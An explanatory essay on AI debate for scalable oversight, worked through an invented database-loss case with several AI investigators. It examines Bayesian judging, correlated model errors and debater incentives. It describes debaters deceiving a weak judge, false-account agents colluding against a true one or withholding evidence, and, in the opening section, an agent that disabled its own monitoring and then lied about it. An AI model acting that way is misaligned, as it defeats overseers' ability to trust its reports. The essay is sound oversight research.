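# Judging Between Many Conflicting Accounts in AI Debate

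## AI debate and what changes with more than two accounts

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two AI agents argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and usually knows less than either agent. Developers can use the verdict as a reward when training the agents, or to check an answer before relying on it.

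AI debate belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways for people or weaker models to supervise systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. In *Writeup*, a summary of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hired physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist can get away with lazy and incorrect ones. An AI model rated by people is in the same position once it knows more than they do. The difficulty extends to what AI agents report about themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a program's monitoring and then falsely told the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

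### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Both agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner, under an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so an agent gains by exposing its opponent's mistakes as well as by making a good case. The agents therefore gain nothing by covering for each other, at least within the game. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) still lists collusion as a limitation, because advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

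Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Other considerations, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers, never come up, and Irving and colleagues count this as a strength. The full tree of points and counterpoints is too large for a person to read, but if both agents pick their strongest move each time, the single path they trace is evidence about the whole tree. In the same way, a Go player too weak to evaluate professional moves can learn from watching one professional game to the end and counting the score.

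All this depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where the claim holds, they hope training will push both agents toward honesty, because an agent that makes a false statement risks losing to an opponent who can find the flaw. They also want the judge to reward an agent for admitting ignorance if it can defend that admission against an opponent who says the question can be answered.

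An analogy from complexity theory suggests how far a weak judge could reach. Replace the person with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it stays fast as questions get longer. Working alone, *H* can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent hands it a proposed solution to check, it can handle the larger class NP. With two opposed agents taking turns, the outcome of perfect play on a question *q* is the truth value of

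∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until *H* says yes. With polynomially many turns, these formulas cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes illustrates the mechanism. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is also false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until one number remains, which the judge can test directly. For a number with *n* binary digits, this takes about *n* rounds, whereas checking every number would take about 2ⁿ tests. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, since nobody expects trained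 models to play perfectly.

The formula has two kinds of move, Alice's "there is" and Bob's "for all," and no obvious place for a third party with its own account. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) has no obvious place for one either. Its game-theoretic model of when debate leads to true answers defines a debate as a game between two players whose payoffs satisfy u₂ = −u₁.

### Consultancy and multi-agent discussion

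To test whether the second debater helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions and then decides. The experimenters pick the expert's side at random, so the expert defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a person rates an unreliable expert and nobody contradicts it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same situation.

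Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object to assigning the consultant's answer at random. They argue that a consultant who has to defend an answer it would not endorse is an artificially weak baseline, so they use "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it produced itself. The measured advantage of debate over consultancy therefore depends partly on which form of consultancy it is compared with.

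A different family of methods is often called "multi-agent debate," though "multi-agent discussion" is less confusing. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the standard version, in which several models answer a question independently, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and then take a majority vote. There is no judge, and the aim is to get a more accurate answer rather than to supervise the models. Despite its title, Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* is mostly about debate before a judge, where the debaters need not converge. Choi and colleagues found on seven benchmarks that a vote on the initial answers, before any discussion, accounted for most of the improvement. In their mathematical model, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. These results are fairly strong evidence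 against the value of discussion, but they have little bearing on whether an opponent's criticism helps a judge.

### What two sides give the judge

If exactly one of two answers, A and B, is right, a judge who refutes B has established A without having to understand the case for A. This greatly helps a judge who knows less than the debaters, because a single flaw, found by an expert and small enough for a layperson to check, can settle the question.

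Refuting one answer establishes the other only if the two cover every possibility, and experimenters usually make sure that they do. The reading-comprehension questions that Michael and colleagues used came with four answers each. They kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one and had the judge divide 100% between them, so the judge could not express a suspicion that both were false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, likewise gave one debater a true statement and the other a false one. Barnes and colleagues told the judge that exactly one of the two debaters was being honest. One of their questions was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Although that question has three possible answers, the judge could establish one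 debater's answer by refuting the other's.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's researchers have one agent solve a mathematics problem and a critic argue that the solution is wrong. These roles also cover every possibility, whatever the problem, because a solution is either right or wrong. The rewards are complementary too. If a fraction *r* of the judge's repeated votes favor the solver, the solver receives *r* and the critic receives 1 − *r*.

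The original 2018 rules offer no such guarantee. Alaska and Bali might both be worse than Hawaii. Irving and colleagues say that if Alice abandons Alaska on her second turn and proposes Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The verdict is therefore comparative. Competition is supposed to keep poor answers out: an agent who opens with an inferior destination loses to one who opens with a better one, so well-trained agents should open with the best. This prediction is about agents near optimal play, and it does not let a judge facing two possibly mistaken agents conclude that one of them must be right.

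Even when two answers are exhaustive, the judge has to refute an answer itself, not just an argument for it. Barnes and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. Under their rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could win with an argument too large for anyone to search, even when the honest debater knew it had a flaw somewhere.

### Four explanations for one wiped database

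An invented case shows what happens to the inference when there are more accounts, an account being one agent's statement of what happened together with its explanation of the evidence. A company loses its main database overnight. Four AI agents look into it, and each gives the judge a different cause:

- a script error, in which faulty code deleted the data;
- a mistake by the migration agent, an AI agent whose job was to move the data to a new system;
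- an intruder, who broke in and deleted the data;
- a disk failure, which destroyed the data without anyone deleting it.

Everyone agrees on four pieces of evidence:

- E1: the log has the delete command under the migration agent's credentials.
- E2: the log has no unfamiliar login.
- E3: someone or something muted an alert ten minutes earlier.
- E4: the disks test as healthy.

Each account names a single cause for the loss, so at most one of them can be true. (Real causes are often less tidy. A migration agent might run a faulty script, and then two of the agents would each be half right.)

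Most of these accounts can be made to fit most of the evidence. The agent who blames an intruder can suppose that the credentials were stolen, which would explain E1 and perhaps E2. The agent who blames the script can say that it ran under the migration agent's credentials. The muted alert looks like an intruder's preparation, but the migration agent might also have muted it before work it thought was routine. Only the disk failure account is very hard to defend, since the disks are healthy and a failing disk does not issue delete commands.

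Suppose the judge rejects the disk failure. If the intruder were the only other account, and one of the two had to be true, the judge could conclude that there was an intruder. With four accounts, the judge can conclude much less, because the script, the migration agent and the intruder all remain, as does the hypothesis that all four accounts are false, or "none of these." For example, an employee who knew the migration agent's password could have muted the alert and deleted the data on purpose. This would be consistent with all four pieces of evidence, but none of the four agents has proposed it.

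In general, a judge who hears *n* incompatible accounts faces *n* + 1 hypotheses, since all the accounts could be wrong, and each refutation removes only one. To establish an account purely by elimination, the judge has to refute the other *n* − 1 and also rule out "none of these," which no agent is assigned to defend. A two-sided debate leaves the other hypotheses out without refuting them. If the company paired the agent blaming the disks with the agent blaming an intruder and told the judge to choose, the second agent would win because the disks are healthy, even though healthy disks would also be expected after a script error or a mistake by the migration agent.

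One possible repair is to give each account its own critic, as Kenton and colleagues do with each solution, and to hold four separate debates on whether each account is true. Each debate then covers every possibility again. But the judge's four yes-or-no verdicts can combine in sixteen ways, and only five of those uphold at most one account. Nothing in the separate debates stops the judge from upholding both the intruder and the script error. A critic who wins has shown only that one account is false, so the judge is back to working by elimination.

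### Agents, accounts and possible answers

"More than two" can refer to the number of agents, the number of distinct accounts or the number of possible answers, and each can increase without the others.

A debate can have more agents without having more accounts. Irving and colleagues sketch a variant of debate that uses a fresh pair of agents at every step, so that a later agent has no reason to defend a lie told by an earlier one on the same side. This debate could involve dozens of agents and still have two sides. Extra agents also don't always add independent opinions. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among three copies of the same model and estimated how many independent voters the group was equivalent to. The estimate fell toward one over repeated rounds, while copies that reconsidered the questions without seeing each other's answers stayed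 considerably more independent. So if twenty agents investigated the database and seventeen of them blamed an intruder after reading each other's reports, the judge would have at most four accounts to consider, and the seventeen might be worth little more than a single opinion.

The number of possible answers can matter even when there are only two agents. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues had two agents reveal pixels of an image to a judge who could not see the rest of it. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and the judge compared only the two named digits, the honest agent won 88.9% of games with six pixels. When the liar named nothing and won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong digits, the honest agent won only 74.4%. With four pixels, its win rate fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. Holding each side to one stated claim made the liar's task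 much harder, but the comparison doesn't isolate the number of possible answers, because the uncommitted liar could also adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed.

The digit game has a complete list of ten answers, but nobody can list every way to lose a database, so the judge in the database case can never be sure that the accounts include the true one. A fifth agent proposing a new cause, such as the employee with the password, would help by making it less likely that the true cause is missing. But the judge would also have to rule out one more account before accepting any of the others.

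## How an ideal judge would weigh many accounts

Elimination took the judge in the database case only as far as dropping the disk failure. To choose among the rest, the judge has to treat them as more or less probable, and the standard way to do that is Bayes' rule. It needs two numbers for each hypothesis. The prior is the hypothesis's probability before the judge looks at the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging*, give the rule for any number of hypotheses, H₁ to Hₙ, and evidence E:

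P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / [P(E | H₁) P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ) P(Hₙ)]

The left side is the posterior, the hypothesis's probability given the evidence. The divisor is a sum over every hypothesis on the judge's list, so the posteriors add up to 100% whether or not the list contains the true hypothesis.

### The database case in numbers

Suppose the judge starts with five hypotheses (the four accounts and "none of these") and gives each a prior of 0.2. The table gives made-up likelihoods for the delete command under the migration agent's credentials (E1), the absence of an unfamiliar login (E2), the muted alert (E3) and the healthy disks (E4). If the four items are independent under a hypothesis, multiplying across its row gives the likelihood of all the evidence together.

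| Hypothesis | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | Product | Posterior | Posterior without "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script error | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.0086 | 3% | 3% |
| Migration agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.1539 | 54% | 61% |
| Intruder | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.0912 | 32% | 36% |
| Disk failure | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| None of these | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0336 | 12% | – |

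The migration agent has the highest probability, 54%, so even an ideal judge who names it will be wrong 46% of the time. Removing the option "none of these" raises that probability to 61%, although the judge has learned nothing about the migration agent.

Evidence matters only where its likelihood differs between accounts, which is what makes it diagnostic. Take just the migration agent and the intruder. E1 favors the migration agent by 1.5 to 1 and E2 favors it by 4.5 to 1, while E3 favors the intruder by 4 to 1. E4 makes no difference, because healthy disks are equally likely either way, even though they all but rule out a disk failure. Multiplying the ratios leaves the migration agent ahead by about 1.7 to 1. (Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the intelligence method, uses a similar table with marks for consistent and inconsistent evidence in place of probabilities.)

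### Three agents with the same story

Now two more agents join the case and both blame an intruder. One thinks the intruder came in through a contractor's laptop, the other through a flaw in the company's website, and both variants fit the evidence exactly as well as the original. If the judge again gives every hypothesis an equal prior, now 1/7, the total probability of an intruder rises from 32% to 58% and the migration agent falls from 54% to 33%. Nobody has found new evidence, but the judge has raised the prior of an intruder from 1/5 to 3/7 because more agents proposed one.

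If twenty agents told the intruder story, its share would pass 90%. Even the disk failure could reach 50% with nearly 1,300 agents. So whoever can add agents to the debate has a good deal of control over the verdict.

To correct this, the judge groups the accounts by the event they describe, assigns each group a prior, and then divides that prior among the group's members. This gives the three intruder accounts a combined prior of 0.2, and the posteriors return to 32% for an intruder and 54% for the migration agent.

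But the result depends on how the judge groups the accounts. A judge might reasonably group the script error and the migration agent as "internal mistakes," leaving four groups with a prior of 0.25 each. The two internal mistakes then get 0.125 each. With the same likelihoods as before, the intruder becomes the most probable account, at 44% to the migration agent's 37%.

People seem to be prone to this even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people typically start by giving equal probabilities to whatever categories they see listed, then adjust too little. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the domain, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found a similar effect with diagrams of what can go wrong in a system.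 People judged a cause more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one, and they were "quite insensitive" to causes the diagram left out.

The judge can get better priors from outside the debate, such as from a record of how companies have lost databases. If intruders caused a tenth of comparable losses, the prior for an intruder is 0.1, however many agents blame an intruder. The judge still has to decide which past losses are comparable, but the debaters can't change the record by repeating themselves.

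### What agreement between agents is worth

A judge who groups accounts can still count agreement between agents as evidence. If three agents separately conclude that there was an intruder, the judge can in principle treat each conclusion as a further piece of evidence with its own likelihood. Suppose an agent blames an intruder 60% of the time when there was one and 20% of the time when there wasn't. One such report favors an intruder by 3 to 1, and three independent reports favor it by 27 to 1. If the three agents are copies of a model that always reach the same conclusion, their reports together still favor an intruder by only 3 to 1.

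The reports are even less useful to a judge who has already filled in the table. If the agents based their conclusions only on E1 to E4, a judge who also counted those conclusions would be counting the same evidence twice. The reports would then be useful mainly for checking whether the judge had read the evidence correctly.

Agents built on different models don't come close to independence either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes with the formula

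effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of models and φ the average correlation. For the nine models the answer is about 2.2, and at this correlation no number of models could get past about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. On the same measure, though, human annotators came out at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

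Forecasting avoids the difficulty, because events show who was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasts, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the seventeen agents who blame an intruder count as 2.3 effective votes at a correlation of 0.39 and 1.3 at 0.77. The formula is only a rough guide here, because it was made for averages and the judge needs likelihoods.

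Picking agents from different companies is the obvious fix, and it does less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

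Two models with error rates of 10% and 5%, for example, would both be wrong on 0.5% of false claims if they erred independently, and on 5% if the worse model also made every error the better one made. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared error only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the rate of shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's own error rate affected the rate of shared error at least as much as the correlation did.

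Choosing the most accurate models may not give a judge independent accounts. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models also have more strongly correlated errors. A judge also can't simply ask one model repeatedly and trust it when it is consistent. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and concluded that a model's agreement with itself indicates correctness only under some conditions. Ding also found that confident errors recurred across providers.

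The true account can be present even when most accounts are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote often discards a correct minority answer that a judge who weighs the accounts by their evidence might keep.

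### Why adding detail makes an account less probable

An agent can add detail to improve its account's fit, which is the probability the account gives to what was observed. Suppose the agent blaming an intruder adds that the intruder had stolen the migration agent's password. This would explain both E1 and E2, so their likelihoods might rise to 0.95 and 0.7. The likelihood of all the evidence would then rise from 0.09 to 0.51, above the migration agent's 0.15. A judge who left the prior at 0.2 would end up 72% sure of this story.

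The prior can't stay at 0.2, though, because that was the prior for an intruder of any kind. If one intruder in ten would have had this password, the detailed account has a prior of 0.02 and a posterior of about 18%, while the posterior for an intruder of any kind is still 32%. The added detail makes the account fit the evidence better but lowers its prior. In general, the probability that two things are both true can't exceed the probability of either one.

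Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break this rule when the added detail supplies a cause or a motive. They described Mr. P., an importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked students to rank how likely the police were to reach various conclusions. One group's list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees," and 23% ranked this as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict. Another group's list added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police," and 50% ranked this version as more likely than drug addiction, although Mr. P. could have killed the employee for many other reasons.

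Professional forecasters did no better at a conference in 1982. One group put the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average, while a second group put the probability of a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman note that an attorney who fills gaps in a case with guesses about motive or method may make the case seem stronger to a jury, although "such additions can only lower probability."

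Asking for counts instead of percentages can help a lot. In one study, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% wrongly gave the second a higher figure. The error rate fell to 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men fit each description, and to 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55. A judge could similarly ask how many of 100 such losses an intruder would have caused, and then how many of those intruders would have had the migration agent's password.

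### Giving "none of these" a number

The 12% for "none of these" rests on likelihoods that are hard to defend. We can say how often an intruder would mute an alert, but it is much harder to say how often an unspecified cause would. Statisticians argued over this in a 1962 discussion, which the Error Statistics blog reprints in *G.A. Barnard* (2017). Leonard Savage argued that one can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else," although the probability of the data given "something else" will be "particularly vague." George Barnard replied that a hypothesis has to be well defined before anyone can compute a likelihood from it, and asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else." Dennis Lindley thought the objection was irrelevant because a posterior only describes the hypotheses on the list, and if someone thinks of a new one tomorrow, "of course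 we bring it in."

Lindley's reply correctly describes the 61% in the table, which is the migration agent's probability if one of the four accounts is true. Barnard worried that people then forget this condition and compare probabilities from different lists.

This matters for a judge who has to act, because the decision depends on whether the migration agent is at fault, not on whether it is at fault assuming that one of the four agents is right.

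Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, show how badly a short list of hypotheses can mislead. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant, and all five test positive for Salmonella. The inspector expects 1% of dishes to be infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one, so the results favor a careless kitchen by more than three million to one. The inspector then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. If all three hypotheses had equal priors, contaminated strips would now have a probability above 99.9%. The warning sign was that even a careless kitchen had only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of producing five positives.

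They propose keeping "none of these" on the list but leaving its prior and likelihood unspecified. The judge then can't compute any posterior outright, but can still compute the ratios between the stated accounts, so the migration agent account remains 1.7 times as probable as the intruder account. When someone proposes a new account, its prior comes out of the share reserved for "none of these," and the ratios between the older accounts don't change. Suppose a fifth agent blames an employee who knew the password, and the judge gives this account a prior of 0.02 and a likelihood of 0.54. If the rest of "none of these" keeps its old likelihood, the employee account ends up at 16% and the migration agent account drops to 46%.

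Measurements of AI models offer a rough starting point for the prior. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted how often every model in a pool gets a question wrong. For 67 models from 21 providers, this happened on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). The rate was 7.9% on programming tasks and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions without answer options. Correlations between pairs of models don't reveal this rate. A statistical model fitted to them predicted 2.3% for the mathematics problems. When every model is wrong, any method that must pick one of their answers will fail, including a judge who must pick a debater.

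A judge of four agents should probably start with a higher probability that every account is wrong than Chen's figures give. The members of any smaller group from the same pool would all be wrong at least as often as the full 67. Chen's questions also include easy ones on which the models agree, whereas a judge hears incompatible accounts only when the agents disagree.

### Where the other numbers come from

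The likelihoods of the stated accounts can also be challenged. The LessWrong post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that one has to understand a hypothesis well enough to work out what else would be true if it were. This is a problem for debate, because the judge knows less than the agents. A judge with no experience of computer security can't say how often an intruder leaves no unfamiliar login, and the agents who can say have a stake in the answer.

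One reply is to use ranges. If the judge thinks that between 10% and 40% of intruders would leave no unfamiliar login, the posterior for an intruder lies between 19% and 48%. Another is to find the value at which the verdict changes. The intruder becomes as probable as the migration agent if the likelihood of E2 given an intruder is 0.34 instead of 0.2, or if the judge's prior for an intruder is 1.7 times the prior for the migration agent. The judge then knows which numbers to ask the agents about and can ignore disputes that wouldn't change the result, such as one over the exact likelihood of healthy disks after a script error.

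The post also suggests reporting only likelihood ratios, without priors. That works for comparing two accounts, but as Barnard pointed out in the 1962 discussion, a likelihood ratio doesn't give the odds of one hypothesis against everything else.

Independence is the more serious problem in the database case. The items need to be independent only within each hypothesis, but even this often fails. In the post's example, a sick patient who gets one false negative is more likely to get another from the same kind of test, so the second result adds less than the first. E1 and E2 have the same weakness, because stolen credentials would explain both. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.2 gives 0.12 for the pair, but if every intruder who left no unfamiliar login also used those credentials, the right figure would be 0.2. The intruder's probability would then rise to 44%, nearly equal to the migration agent's.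 The judge can correct for this by asking for the likelihood of E1 and E2 together.

### Averaging over the accounts

A judge who can't settle on one account may still be able to answer the practical question. Bayesian model comparison applies Bayes' rule to whole models of a case. Bayesian model averaging then combines the models' predictions about a further question, weighting each prediction by its model's posterior probability. Suppose the company wants to know whether it would lose the data again if it restored the database and changed nothing. If the probability of another loss is 0.8 after a script error, 0.6 after a mistake by the migration agent, 0.3 after an intruder, 0.1 after a disk failure and 0.3 after any other cause, the weighted average is about 48%. That is high enough to justify changing something first, even if the company doesn't know which account is true.

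Neil and colleagues developed this approach for trials in which the two sides disagree about which facts matter and how they are connected. Each side gets its own Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, and the judge or jury weighs the networks by how probable they make the facts. In their invented murder case, the prosecution cites a threat, an eyewitness and a DNA match, while the defense cites an alibi from the defendant's partner and a friendship between the defendant and the victim. The prosecution's model has a prior of 0.8 and the defense's has 0.2. The facts have a probability of 0.33 under the prosecution's model and 0.05 under the defense's, and the probability of guilt averaged across the two models is 0.962.

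Cross-examination then reveals that the defendant often visited the scene, which explains the DNA, and that the eyewitness had failed to pick out the defendant in an identity parade. A cinema's video also appears to support the alibi. The probability of guilt falls to 0.0003. Much of the fall comes from a single estimate, a probability of 0.001 for such a video if the prosecution is right. But even if that estimate were a hundred times higher, the probability of guilt would be only about 4%.

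The method also has to deal with facts that one side doesn't mention. Neil and colleagues suggest a probability of one half for each fact that is truly irrelevant to a model, so that a side is penalized for ignoring many facts. Applied mechanically, this rule would sometimes reward a side for leaving out a fact. If the agent blaming an intruder didn't mention the missing login and the judge filled in 0.5 instead of 0.2, the intruder would overtake the migration agent, 54% to 36%. But Neil and colleagues let the judge choose another figure where the omission looks strategic, and when several agents are debating, a rival has good reason to point it out.

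Neil and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes exactly one of the models is true and gives little guidance on the priors. They worked through two models in one hypothetical case and didn't test the method on real trials. If the judge distrusts both models, a probability that assumes one of them is right could be "terribly misleading." They suggest adding a third, default model for cases where neither side has proved its account.

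## What debaters gain from arguing when there are many of them

Even an ideal judge depends on the agents to bring evidence and to expose one another's mistakes. Whether they bother depends on what they earn by it. With two debaters on a zero-sum reward, the incentive is plain, and formal models of debate usually assume this case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, counts a set of rules for such a debate as successful if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. (An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone.)

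### Refuting one rival out of five

Suppose the judge gives five accounts a probability of 20% each, leaving "none of these" aside for now, and pays each agent in proportion to its account's final probability. If agent A refutes E's account outright, the four survivors rise to 25%. A gains 5 percentage points, but so do B, C and D, who did nothing. With only two accounts, the same work would have lifted A from 50% to 100%. In general, refuting one of *n* equally probable accounts gives each survivor

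1/(n − 1) − 1/n = 1/(n(n − 1))

which is 50 points with two accounts, 17 with three, 5 with five and about 0.3 with twenty. These figures follow from Bayes' rule and the assumption that agents care only about their own reward. They describe incentives, and trained agents may not respond to them so neatly.

Refuting an account also uses resources, such as computation or one of a limited number of turns. If those resources are worth 10 points of probability to an agent, it will use them to refute a single rival. With five equally likely accounts, no agent will, because each of the four survivors would gain only 5 points, although together they would gain 20.

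Agents may leave a false account unrefuted even when refuting it takes little effort, because each would rather leave it to another. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose an agent loses 2.5 points by refuting E, half of what each survivor gains. If the four agents decide independently and follow the same strategy, each refutes E about 21% of the time in equilibrium, so E's false account survives about 40% of the time. In other equilibria, one particular agent always refutes E, but identical agents have no obvious way to pick that agent. Agents have a further reason to wait, since refutations are worth more when fewer accounts remain. The four refutations needed to get from five accounts to one are worth 5, 8, 17 and 50 points to the last remaining agent.

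Agents would probably also spend more effort promoting their own accounts and less attacking others. With two equally probable accounts, doubling the likelihood of A's account raises its probability from 50% to 67%, and so does halving the likelihood of B's. With five equally probable accounts, doubling the likelihood of A's raises its probability from 20% to 33%, while halving one rival's raises it only to 22%.

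### Attacks on the leader, and alliances

When the accounts aren't equally probable, an agent gains most by refuting the most probable rival. Refuting a rival account whose probability is *q* raises an account's probability from *p* to *p*/(1 − *q*). In the database case, the intruder account had a probability of 32%, the migration agent account 54% and the script error account 3%. The agent blaming an intruder would raise its account to nearly 70% by refuting the migration agent account, but would gain only one percentage point by refuting the script error account. It would therefore gain slightly more, on average, from a bogus objection to the migration agent account with a 3% chance of fooling the judge than from a certain refutation of the script error account.

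This is useful when the leading account is false, since the judge is most likely to accept that account. When the leading account is true, though, only one agent has a reason to defend it and every other agent has a reason to attack it. If four agents each raise one objection per round and the defender can answer only one, nine of the twelve objections are unanswered after three rounds. A judge who lets unanswered arguments stand would then reject the true account. Letting the defender answer every objection would fix this but lengthen the debate.

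Agents with false accounts can also gain by not attacking each other. Suppose the judge gives the accounts of A, B and C a probability of one third each, and C's is true. If A attacks B, B has a reason to spend its turns answering and attacking A. If A and B both attack C instead and succeed, both rise to 50%. They can do this without an explicit agreement if each expects that attacking the other would provoke an attack in return.

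Some evidence may also go unmentioned because it hurts every agent's case. In a debate between two exhaustive answers, any fact that counts against one side helps the other. But in the database case, a badge record showing that an employee who knew the password was in the building that night would make all four accounts less probable, so none of the four agents has a reason to mention it.

The mathematical guarantee behind two-player debate also fails with three or more players. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that secures a fixed average payoff whatever the opponent does. If honesty is such a strategy, an honest debater is safe against any opponent. With more players, an agent's payoff depends on what the others do to each other, and different equilibria can give it different payoffs. Keeping the total reward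 constant doesn't restore the guarantee. Any two-player game can be given a constant total by adding a third player who loses whatever the first two win. If the first two gained by cooperating in the original game, they still do in the new one.

Irving and colleagues also note that solving a two-player zero-sum game from a table of its payoffs is in the class P, while games with more players require the larger class PPAD, for which nobody knows a fast general method. They add that the most impressive self-play results came from two-player zero-sum games. They still thought that their many-agent variant, which uses a fresh pair at each step, might be stronger than ordinary debate if researchers could work out how to train and judge it.

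### When more interested parties reveal more

Economists have studied a similar question for decades, with lobbyists, lawyers or sellers in place of AI agents, and some of their results favor having many debaters. The classic paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), concerns parties who can withhold facts but can't fake them. Milgrom and Roberts found that a judge who is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the facts and the parties' preferences may not need competition. Such a judge treats silence as bad news. If a seller doesn't disclose a product's quality, the buyer assumes the worst, so every seller with a better product will disclose. They found that competition isn't generally enough for a judge who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

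Opposed interests help the judge when each side can prove the truth. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) consider two oppositely biased parties and a judge choosing between two actions. Whichever action is right, one party wants it. If the judge were about to choose wrongly, that party could disclose the proof, so the judge chooses correctly in every equilibrium.

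The same argument extends to five accounts and is a serious objection to the pessimism above. An agent that can prove its own account goes from 20% to 100% and keeps the whole gain. Free-riding is a problem mainly when the true account can be established only by ruling out the others. But the argument applies only if an agent holds the true account and has evidence the judge can check. A quoted log entry might qualify, but an agent's opinion about how intruders usually behave would not. And if the true cause is "none of these," no agent gains by proving it.

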